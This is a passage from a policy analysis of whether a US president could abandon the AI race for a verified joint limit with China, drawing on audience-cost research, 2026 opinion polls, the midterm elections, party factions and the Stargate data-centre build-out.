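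If they are right, a president would do better to say that the facts about AI had changed than to admit that the race had been a mistake. If Levy and his colleagues are right, he would also have to persuade voters that other governments would still believe American promises. A signed agreement with inspections might help, because it would replace the old commitment with one that other countries could see him keep.

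Evers and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether Trump's supporters would forgive him for making foreign threats and then dropping them. Respondents punished him much as they would another president, and he too could reduce the damage by justifying the change. Trump's repeated changes of course on chips may have done him so little political damage because few voters were following them, rather than because voters forgive him.

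### Breaking a promise and having made it

Tomz's comparison combines two objections to an empty threat. Some people object that the president broke his word, and others that he threatened war at all. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated them into an inconsistency cost and a belligerence cost:

*audience cost = inconsistency cost + belligerence cost*

To do this, they needed to know how people judged a president who made a threat and carried it out. With that group added, the arithmetic is

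*(stay out − back out) = (stay out − go in) + (go in − back out)*

where each term is the approval of a president who took that course. The first bracket on the right is the belligerence cost and the last is the inconsistency cost.

With the averages from Levy and his colleagues, the equation becomes (51 − 29) = (51 − 53) + (53 − 29), or 22 = −2 + 24. The −2 would mean there was no belligerence cost and respondents slightly preferred the president who had threatened war. But he had also sent troops to help a country under attack, and respondents may have liked that enough to overlook the threat.

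The case of the president who promised to stay out and then fought makes it possible to correct for this. The calculation assumes that voters punish inconsistency equally in both directions, and it uses *I* for the inconsistency cost and *B* for the belligerence cost. When the United States stays out, the president who made the threat has broken his word, so voters punish him for both inconsistency and belligerence, and *I + B* = 22. When it fights, they punish him only for belligerence and the other president only for inconsistency, so the gap between the two is *I − B* = 12. The two equations give an inconsistency cost of 17 points and a belligerence cost of 5. On the same assumption, sending troops was itself worth 7 points, which is why the simpler calculation missed the cost of the threat.

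These figures are rough, because they depend on averages with wide margins of error and because voters may not punish inconsistency equally in both directions. Levy and his colleagues suggest they do not, because people more readily assume that a president who joins a war has learned something new. Respondents were 8 points more likely to believe this of a president who had backed in than of one who had backed out. If this difference explains the whole gap, the belligerence cost could be close to zero.

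Kertzer and Brutger, however, concluded from their own experiment that the traditional design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the result depends heavily on who supports the leader. An average can hide these differences between supporters. According to Casler and Clark's (2021) description of the research in *Trade Rage*, some people disapprove of threats in general while others dislike the weakness of backing down. A president whose supporters are mostly hawks would suffer more for retreating than one whose supporters never wanted the threat.

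The method also applies to a president who promised to win the AI race and then signs a mutual limit. In an invented example, 50 per cent of voters would approve of a president who signed the limit without ever having promised to win. The promise itself would lower approval by 3 points among voters who dislike talk of a race, breaking it would lower approval by 8 points, and signing the limit would earn 6 points more approval than continuing to race.

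| Imaginary president | Calculation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Made no promise, signs the limit | Starting point | 50% |
| Promised to win, signs the limit | 50 − 3 − 8 | 39% |
| Promised to win, keeps racing | 50 − 3 − 6 | 41% |

The audience cost is 11 points, the difference between 50 and 39 per cent. But the president has already made his promise, so he loses the 3 points whether or not he signs. He would have 39 per cent if he signed and 41 per cent if he didn't, so signing would lose him only 2 points. If he had a reason good enough to halve the inconsistency cost, he would have 43 per cent after signing, 2 points more than if he didn't sign.

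If voters instead dislike the limit by 6 points, the president who keeps racing has 53 per cent, and signing lowers that by 14 points. The audience cost is still 11 points, since both presidents in that comparison sign the limit. A president therefore cannot decide whether to sign from an estimate of the audience cost alone. He also needs opinion polls on whether voters want a limit.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made a similar objection to Tomz's experiment, which had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the political damage of going to war. The comparison matters because a leader who must either back down or fight might choose whichever does less damage. Trager and Vavreck ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war.

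### The record of real crises

Survey respondents judge a leader on little more than one crisis. Scholars who looked for the same reaction in real crises mostly failed to find it. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of audience costs, even though Snyder's account of strategic myths suggests that leaders do become trapped. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen disputes between great powers and was also doubtful.

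Snyder and Borghard gave several reasons why audience costs rarely mattered in the cases they studied. Leaders avoided unambiguous commitments because they thought them unwise. Voters cared more about what a policy achieved than about whether their leader had been consistent. They also cared about the country's honour and reputation for resolve, whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents did not think about American voters the way the theory assumes. Audience costs did play a secondary part in a few cases, but in those the public had been hawkish before the leader said anything.

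Supporters of the theory reply that the historical record is a misleading sample. A leader who expects voters to punish backing down severely will either avoid making a threat or carry it out. The leaders who make threats and then back down will mostly be those who expected little punishment, so large audience costs could be common but rarely visible.

This selection can even reverse the expected pattern. In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, a companion article from 1994, Fearon considered a country known to have a strong interest in defending an ally. Only a very determined enemy will challenge it there, so its threats may fail more often over the allies it cares about most. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to overcome the problem by using a model of leaders' choices to estimate audience costs from real disputes, instead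 of counting how many leaders suffered them.

The reply about selection explains why these scholars found few leaders who suffered for backing down, but it is a weaker answer to the finding that voters cared about results. The experiments and the history may both be right, since people dislike inconsistency when a survey points it out, but in a real crisis they have other things to think about, such as whether there is a war.

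Selection also makes it harder to learn from the record on AI. Trump's reversals over chips do not prove that he could reverse anything, because he may have chosen only changes that he expected to lose him little support. Neither he nor Biden accepted a mutual limit, but neither seems to have wanted one, so their refusal is weak evidence of how many voters they would have lost by accepting one.

### From military threats to a technology race

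In the experiments, the president threatens to send forces if the attack continues, then sends none when it does, so he has clearly broken his word. A pledge to win the AI race is less precise because it contains no deadline and no test of victory. Levy and his colleagues suspect that their respondents punished broken threats more heavily than broken promises to stay out partly because the threats were so explicit, while people probably understood a promise to stay out as meaning "at this time". A president might hope that voters had understood his pledge to win as loosely.

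The vagueness would help him most with people who had paid little attention. Activists, rival candidates and members of Congress would know what he had said and could easily contrast it with a joint ceiling on American and Chinese models. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If a president had said that and then agreed not to win, his opponents could use the contradiction in a simple advertisement.

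Time would help him too. Brutger, now at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that survey experiments are the most likely place to find audience costs, because respondents usually learn that the leader has backed down just after reading his threat. A president who changed course in 2028 would be going back on a plan published in 2025, though television and social media can make an old promise feel recent.

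Levy and his colleagues asked people whether they approved of how the president had handled one situation, which is a narrower question than how they would vote. Somebody who disapproved might still vote for his party because of taxes or abortion. A 22-point penalty in such a survey would probably mean a much smaller loss of votes at an election, and perhaps none if the president changed course soon after the previous election.

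The experiment closest in subject is about tariffs. Casler and Clark described a trade dispute in which the president kept things as they were, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. They varied the president's party and whether the other country was China, Canada or unnamed. Even this experiment differs from the AI race, because a president who threatens tariffs is asking the other country to do something, while the race policy includes no demand that China could meet to end it.

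They also recall how Trump retreated from a threat of his own. In December 2018 he put off a tariff increase on China until March, and by late February he had extended the deadline indefinitely. He never had to announce that he had backed down. A president could slow the AI race in the same gradual way, for example by postponing the largest training runs for six months and then renewing the delay.

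A mutual limit also differs from an empty threat because the president gets something in return, so voters may judge the bargain as well as the broken promise. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) reports a survey experiment in which, in certain conflicts, approval depended on whether the two sides had divided a disputed good fairly, and voters favoured equal divisions. If the offer was less than equal, a leader who wanted approval had reason to risk fighting instead.

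People who believe the United States is a year ahead might see an equal cap on training as giving up that lead for nothing, even if the cap sounds fair. A freeze that preserved the lead would avoid that complaint, but Xi would be less likely to accept it.

In the same experiment, aggressive language from a foreign leader made compromise less politically rewarding for the president at home and war more so. How much support a president would lose by accepting a limit would therefore depend partly on what Xi said while Americans were debating it. If he boasted of having stopped the United States, the president could lose more support over the boast than over the broken pledge.

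Who proposes the deal may also matter. Brutger found that a leader could reduce his losses by proposing a compromise instead of accepting someone else's, an advantage he calls proposal power. A president might therefore want to announce the outline of a limit before Chinese diplomats do.

### Declaring victory

To avoid being accused of inconsistency, a president could say that the United States had already won. He could point to its lead in models and chips, describe a limit as the way to preserve that lead, and claim to have done exactly what he promised. Voters who accepted this would have no broken promise to punish. Trump had already loosened his own standard by November 2026, when he asked only that guardrails not leave the country in "a deep second position".

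The written policy makes it harder for a president to claim that the US has won the race. NSPM-11 commits the administration to an "enduring" advantage, a goal that is never finally met because the advantage has to be maintained. A president could sign a new memorandum to replace it, but he would first have to explain why the race was over while American companies were still training larger and larger models. His more attentive critics would also ask why the US needed its rival's consent to slow down if it had already won.

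The claim could look foolish if a Chinese laboratory released a model that beat the best American system a few months after the ceremony. The president would then seem to have misjudged the race as well as abandoned it, and according to the account in Duck of Minerva, voters punish the appearance of incompetence most. Claiming a narrower success, such as having kept the lead long enough to negotiate from strength, would be less risky because a later Chinese advance would not disprove it.

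Xi would also hear the speech. He could hardly present an agreement as fair in China while the American president described it as the terms of a Chinese defeat, and if he responded by calling it an American defeat, he would make it less popular in the United States. The two leaders might choose vaguer language that each could interpret for his own public. That would make the limit easier to sign, but the two countries could end up arguing over what it meant as soon as one thought the other had broken it.

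### The incumbent and his successor

An incumbent who reversed his own policy would face the full penalty for inconsistency, less whatever his explanation saved him. A successor who had never promised to win would avoid that penalty because he would not have broken his word. In the invented example, the successor would start from 50 per cent if he signed the limit and 44 per cent if he did not, so signing would gain him 6 points, whereas the incumbent would lose 2 points by signing.

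The real difference could be smaller. If voters care mainly about whether other countries will believe American commitments, as answers to follow-up questions by Levy and his colleagues suggest, they may also dislike a new president who drops a predecessor's commitment. Snyder and Borghard's findings also suggest this, because voters who want their country to look resolute can object to a concession even from a president who never made a threat. A new president would then still look weak to these voters, though not hypocritical.

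He might also have made promises of his own by then. A candidate in 2028 will probably have to say in a debate whether China may overtake the United States, as Josh Turek did in Iowa, and an opponent could later quote a promise to "not cede ground" against him. If he wants to remain free to accept a limit on AI, he would be wiser to promise safety or security than victory. He could also campaign on seeking an agreement with China, but he would then have to answer for it if he didn't try.

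If JD Vance succeeded Trump, he would have less freedom to change course than a newcomer. As vice president he has defended the administration's approach to AI companies, so voters could reasonably hold him to its promises, although he could argue that the technology had changed since 2025. Republicans may have one advantage, since some experiments suggest that hawkish leaders lose less public support than doves when they act in a conciliatory way.

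Trump has promised to win the AI race more often than anyone, so he would have the most to explain if he changed course, but he will never need votes for himself again. He could justify a limit by citing new information from a serious accident or a failed test. If voters didn't believe him, the next Republican candidate could lose votes. That candidate would therefore have reason to object before Trump signed, and so would Republican members of Congress who faced an election sooner.

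## What voters and the parties want in 2026

A president who breaks his promise to win the AI race will lose less support if voters like what he does instead. In 2026 most Americans worried about AI and wanted the government to regulate it. Majorities in several polls also wanted to slow AI down, even at some risk to the American lead. But no pollster appears to have published national polling on a slowdown by both the United States and China.

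Politicians often cite a poll on one opinion about AI as evidence of another. But a voter who fears AI may still want their country to build it first, and one who would accept a joint limit with other countries may oppose their own country slowing down alone.

### Worry about AI

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a survey for the news site Politico that month, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard's summary in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

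In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

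A joint limit on the most capable models would address only some of these fears. When Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A limit on training larger models might not help him, since companies could still use existing systems.

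### Support for regulation

Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans support regulating AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91 per cent of respondents thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly.

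Advocacy groups have published similar results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours regulation and has an interest in such findings, but they match those of Quinnipiac and Gallup, which don't have that interest.

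Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president. A president who limited AI by directive would therefore be doing something popular, but few voters would have picked the president to do it.

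Support for regulation is weak evidence of support for a deal with Beijing, because a safety standard can apply to American companies alone, and they can meet it without giving up their lead.

### Slowing down while China carries on

Quinnipiac also gave people four choices for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. Fourteen per cent preferred the present pace and 5 per cent a faster one, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies"), a report on the poll by the Egyptian news site El Balad. In total, 77 per cent wanted American companies to stop or slow down. None of the choices was conditional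 on what China did, but people may not have had China in mind when they answered.

The polling firm Change Research, which works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, put the trade-off more bluntly to 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead in AI to China. Among Republicans, more supported regulation on those terms than opposed it.

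The Politico survey is less encouraging for a president who wants to give up the race. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Politico asked about slowing AI itself, while Change Research asked about stricter rules, which many people may hope will make AI safer without delaying it much.

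Several pollsters got apparently different answers by changing what they put beside safety or speed.

| Pollster | One question | The other question |
|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project | Fastest development, without mentioning China: 19% in favour | Fastest development, after mentioning China: 33% in favour |
| Change Research | Keep America's lead and slow China's progress (March 2025): majority in favour | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead (April 2026): majority in favour |
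| Quinnipiac | Important to keep competing with China: 69% | Safety should come before staying ahead: 81% |
| Fox News and Politico | A careful approach, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox): 8 in 10 for care | Slow down and potentially fall behind (Politico): split |

The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, offers the cleanest comparison because its survey varied only whether the question mentioned China. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier. Mentioning China moved 14 per cent of respondents towards the fastest option, but two-thirds still rejected that option. The Fox and Politico questions differ in more than one respect. Fox presented care and speed as alternatives without saying that care might leave the country behind, while Politico stated that risk.

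The share of people who say winning is important also depends on which answers pollsters count. Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation, asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Forty-three per cent called it extremely or very important, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. Quinnipiac's 69 per cent probably includes people who called competition with China only somewhat important, as its guardrails figure does. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as highly important, well below the shares for human control and jobs.

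### Slowing down together

The nearest poll to mutual restraint came shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, a communications group, paid YouGov to question 1,000 registered voters between 10 and 14 September. The Hong Kong-based China Review News Agency's *民意反差* (2026) ("A contrast in public opinion") reports the results:

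- 79 per cent thought that working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served American national security.
- 85 per cent preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as fast as possible.
- 82 per cent supported common safety rules to make it harder to use new technology to create or modify dangerous pathogens.

Democrats were more supportive of cooperation than Republicans, but about three-quarters of Republicans also supported it. Only 34 per cent of voters thought the United States should treat China as an adversary in AI development.

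These are large majorities, but voters were not asked whether they would accept a limit on American AI. A hotline or a shared method of testing models would count as working with China without slowing anyone down. The statement that 79 per cent agreed with also covered nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, so some people might have agreed because of those. The sponsors, who favour cooperation, chose the questions.

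An older poll, conducted by the AI Policy Institute in June 2024 and reported by TIME, comes closer to measuring support for a limit. It asked what the United States should do with its lead in AI. Half of respondents wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 per cent wanted to race ahead of China. The first option would also restrain the United States, but the question left America in charge of enforcement, and Xi is unlikely to accept those terms.

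A CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but also wanted to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). The US may not be able to do both if it slows down alone. A joint limit could achieve both if it slowed both countries and preserved the American lead.

A joint slowdown would probably have majority support when a president first announced it. Most of the 77 per cent who told Quinnipiac that American companies should stop or slow down would presumably be at least as willing if Chinese companies did the same. Some voters who refused to fall behind in the Politico survey might also support it, since a mutual limit reduces that risk. But others might support an American safety rule and still oppose any agreement with Beijing. In the America's New Majority Project survey,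 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese government to keep an agreement on AI.

Opponents would exploit that distrust, and initial support could then fall. To find out how far, a president should poll voters on a specific limit with inspections in both countries, then ask again after telling them that critics expect China to cheat. The poll should also ask whether the issue would change their vote.

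Voters' ages might count against him too. In the YouGov poll, 46 per cent of people aged 65 and over saw China as an adversary in AI, compared with 15 per cent of those under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates, especially in primaries, so the people who choose a party's candidates are probably more suspicious of a deal than the public as a whole.

### How much AI weighed on votes before the election

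Voters have strong opinions about AI, but it is not their main political issue. In a September poll by the newsletter Strength In Numbers and the polling firm Verasight, 38 per cent of respondents named prices as the most important problem facing the country, more than chose any other issue (Strength In Numbers, *Poll*, 2026). In a Financial Times and Focaldata poll of 2,152 people from 7 to 11 August, the top issues were inflation, jobs and the economy, and war (Colorado Politics, *Majority of Americans say they're worse off financially since Trump took office*, 2026).

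Voters also had not decided which party to trust with AI. Republicans did better than Democrats in the Financial Times survey and had a small advantage in a September poll by The New York Times and Siena (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's own performance. Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress, which suggests that their slight advantage on AI did little to help them.

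Some voters say they would punish a politician over AI. Demand Progress, a left-wing advocacy group, commissioned a survey of 2,257 likely voters, published in December 2025. Among Democratic voters, 61 per cent said they would be less inclined to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to ban state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Questions like this tend to exaggerate an issue's effect because they ask people to consider it in isolation, whereas at an election voters would also be thinking about prices, abortion and the other candidate.

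### What the midterms showed

The November elections left Democrats with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30, their first majority since 2011. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, because more than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

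Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in the poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Some news reports quoted the combined 56 per cent, while reports that data centres were decisive for about a quarter of voters counted only the "crucial" answers. Seventy-six per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

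CBS also found that more than half of voters considered "AI data centers" a major factor, but not the most important issue (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). This may not be independent confirmation, because the polling firm SSRS conducted exit polls for a group of large media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026), so NBC and CBS were probably reporting the same interviews. CBS's wording may also explain why some accounts treated answers about data centers as a verdict on AI in general.

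Voters could call several issues crucial or major, and nearly nine in ten did so for the cost of living. A voter among the 56 per cent who said the same of data centres might have chosen the same candidate because of grocery bills alone.

Opposition to data centres was also mostly local. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words, and described the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Sixty-five per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Of all respondents, 28 per cent mentioned damage to the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, and 10 per cent the price of electricity and water. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its companies. Only this last group's reasons had much to do with limiting frontier models, and even they might prefer American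 rules to an agreement with Xi.

The researchers nevertheless think the issue helped Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and other characteristics. But some people may have turned against data centres after hearing a Democratic candidate they already liked, so this does not show that the issue changed votes. Most self-identified Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican.

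Individual races give mixed evidence on whether opposing data centres wins votes. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centres and won his seat. The Republican Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton followed Governor Abbott in turning against data centres late in the campaign, and both men lost. In Wisconsin, pollsters at Marquette University found strong opposition to data centres before the election, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

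CBS News (2026) called the result "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". In exit polls, most voters said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and attacking Iran had been wrong. Nearly two-thirds blamed him for rising costs. In a pre-election poll by NPR, PBS News and Marist, 45 per cent of registered voters described their choice for Congress as a vote against him (Texas Public Radio's *Poll* (2026)). The exit polls do not support the view of Aidan Yao, an investment strategist whom Free Press Journal also quotes, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

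The election showed that a politician can oppose part of the AI build-out and win, even in Texas. But it was not a vote for mutual restraint. A voter could want to stop a data centre in his county without having any opinion on China, and if it was stopped, American laboratories could still train their models somewhere else.

### Divisions among Republicans

Trump, Speaker Mike Johnson and David Sacks speak for the Republicans who want to develop AI quickly, though all three allow for some caution. In September Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Sacks told AI executives who feared superintelligence that they could simply agree not to build it, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*. Such an agreement among American companies would not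 bind China, which is the same concern Sacks raises about proposed government rules.

The populists distrust the companies themselves. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said after the midterms that data centres had come to represent corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs". In the Demand Progress survey, 74 per cent of Republican voters agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and only 18 per cent trusted the companies to give safety adequate priority. A president could win over some of these people by presenting a joint limit as a restraint on American billionaires as well as on China, though they might still prefer a law that required nothing from Xi.

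China hawks such as Brian Mast, John Moolenaar and Jim Banks have already defied Trump over chip sales. They are less likely than the populists to accept an equal cap, because they want controls to help America win. Some could support strict tests for American models while rejecting any agreement with Beijing, so a president could not count on their votes just because they are interested in safety.

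Republican voters are more divided than their leaders. Just over half told Pew that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and about half told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. Some Republicans must hold both views, unless the two groups together include almost the whole party. A limit that preserved the American lead might appeal most to those who hold both.

### Divisions among Democrats

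The Democrats who want a pact with China include Senator Chris Van Hollen, the sixteen senators who joined his letter to Trump, and Representative Ro Khanna. They come closest to supporting mutual restraint as a policy, though Van Hollen's letter asked Trump only to consider a joint pause.

More Democrats focus on domestic rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, said in September that the country should act "so that we can slow down" the pace of development, but gave no details. Barack Obama advised the party to talk about safety, children and lost jobs. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill on frontier AI to make companies report more safety incidents and accept audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

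These Democrats could help a president who wanted a joint limit, because he would need a domestic law to enforce it. Reporting rules and audits would help the government check whether an American company had exceeded the limit. But Democrats could also pass such rules, tell voters they had dealt with AI, and put off an agreement with China.

Other Democrats attack Trump for being soft on China, especially on chips. Chuck Schumer wants tighter export controls, and Elizabeth Warren and four other senior senators have demanded to know why Trump intervened on behalf of Nvidia's chief executive. Their position is compatible with a cap on training, as long as the president offers no chips in exchange. They would find it harder to support a deal signed by Trump after spending a year telling voters that he could not be trusted with China policy.

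### Who might support a joint limit

The last column of this table is a prediction of how each group would respond if a president kept the chip controls and proposed an equal cap on training, with inspections in both countries. It is based on what each group has said about related questions, since few members of any group have commented on such a cap.

| Group | Main aim | Likely response to the cap |
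|---|---|---|
| Republicans who want speed | Keep the lead, with few binding rules | Oppose it, though some might accept a freeze with America ahead |
| Republican populists | Reduce the power of AI companies | Split between dislike of the companies and distrust of Beijing |
| Republican China hawks | Deny China chips and win the race | Oppose it as giving up an advantage |
| Democrats who want a pact | Agree limits with Xi and verify them | Support it |
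| Democrats who want regulation | Set binding rules for American companies | Probably support it alongside a domestic law |
| Democrats who attack chip sales | Tighten export controls | Undecided, and hostile if the president offers chips |

A coalition would start with the Democrats who want a pact and try to add those who want regulation. Some Republicans might come from the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, lead it. But joining the caucus does not commit a member to a deal with China.

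In the new House, Democrats could pass a law to enforce the cap even if about 40 of them voted against it. Passage would be harder in the Senate, where all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, and so 11 Republicans. Each Democratic vote lost would require another Republican vote. Van Hollen's 17 signatures are far short of either total, although some senators who did not sign might vote for an agreement that already existed.

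The president's party would affect who supported a limit on AI. If Trump signed one, some Republicans might support it even though they would call the same text a surrender under a Democrat, and many Democrats would find it awkward to oppose a pact their colleagues had requested. A Democratic president could expect more support from his own party, but Republicans who want speed and those who want to contain China would have little reason not to attack him. Either president would face criticism from AI companies and from candidates trying to replace him.

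### Likely candidates in 2028

In the Financial Times survey, 41 per cent of Republicans chose JD Vance as their nominee for 2028 and 17 per cent chose Marco Rubio. Kamala Harris led among Democrats with 29 per cent, followed by Governor Gavin Newsom of California with 13 per cent. These figures mostly reflect how well known the candidates were two years before the election.

Vance and Rubio have both publicly supported the race policy. Vance defended the administration's approach to AI companies, and Rubio signed the introduction to Trump's plan. If either became president and accepted a cap, an opponent could use his earlier statements against him.

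Harris would have a similar problem, because when she accepted the Democratic nomination in August 2024, she promised that the United States would lead the world in AI and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". She could argue that a safe agreement was a way of leading, but she could not deny having spoken of winning.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder law that requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both decisions concerned companies operating in California, and neither commits him to supporting or opposing a limit shared with China.

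Khanna, whom commentators often mention as a possible candidate, has called for a binding treaty. Of these politicians, he would have to retract the least if he signed one. Rivals in the primary could make him defend his proposal long before he had the power to negotiate a treaty.

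## The data-centre build-out and the companies behind it

The next president will inherit data centres that companies are building partly with borrowed money because they expect AI to keep improving. A limit on frontier AI could reduce what those companies expect to earn, and the losses could spread to savers, builders and county budgets. The damage would depend mainly on whether the president capped the training of the largest models or stopped construction.

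### What Stargate is

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI's use, starting immediately with $100 billion. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud-computing company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations.

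The government put no money into Stargate. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank was to borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders, and the other $400 billion was to come from existing investors, new investors and lenders. The partners therefore still had to raise much of the money when they announced the $500 billion total beside Trump. Elon Musk, then one of Trump's advisers, said they did not have the money, according to Fierce Sensors' *Trump calls for 'rapid approvals' and coal for electricity generation*.

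Trump promised the companies help with electricity and permits. He said he would use emergency declarations and make it easy for them to generate their own power, Scientific American reported. Later that week he offered "rapid approvals" to anyone else who wanted to build a data centre. He also predicted 100,000 new jobs (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*).

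In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) attributed the investors' confidence to his election victory. An Axios reporter thought the money would probably have come whoever was president, and the dates support her view. Crusoe, which is building the first site in Abilene, Texas, applied for a power plant permit there five months before the White House announcement. It received the permit six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. If a president only stopped endorsing the project, its builders would lose little that they had relied on.

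### What the companies have built

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI used satellite images and company filings to check seven Stargate sites. It put their combined planned capacity at more than nine gigawatts, close to New York City's peak electricity demand (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). The last column of the table adds what Oracle and others have reported since.

| Site | Planned power | Latest reported state |
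|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Nearly complete (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | All permits granted, first chips due within weeks (November) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, with its power supply in doubt (October) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction, no computing power yet (July) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations (April) |
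| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations (April) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (April) |

Abilene is the only site known to be running models. Epoch AI first estimated that 0.6 gigawatts were operating there, then cut the estimate to 0.3 within a week. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings by March, but they were still not in use in June. On 20 November Oracle said that the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, there, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

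The companies have already changed their plans without any limit on AI. In March Oracle and OpenAI gave up a lease, which they had never completed, that would have expanded the Abilene site to about two gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that financing talks had failed and that the extra power would have arrived only when better Nvidia chips were about to replace the ones planned for the site. The companies kept their larger agreement for 4.5 gigawatts at other sites.

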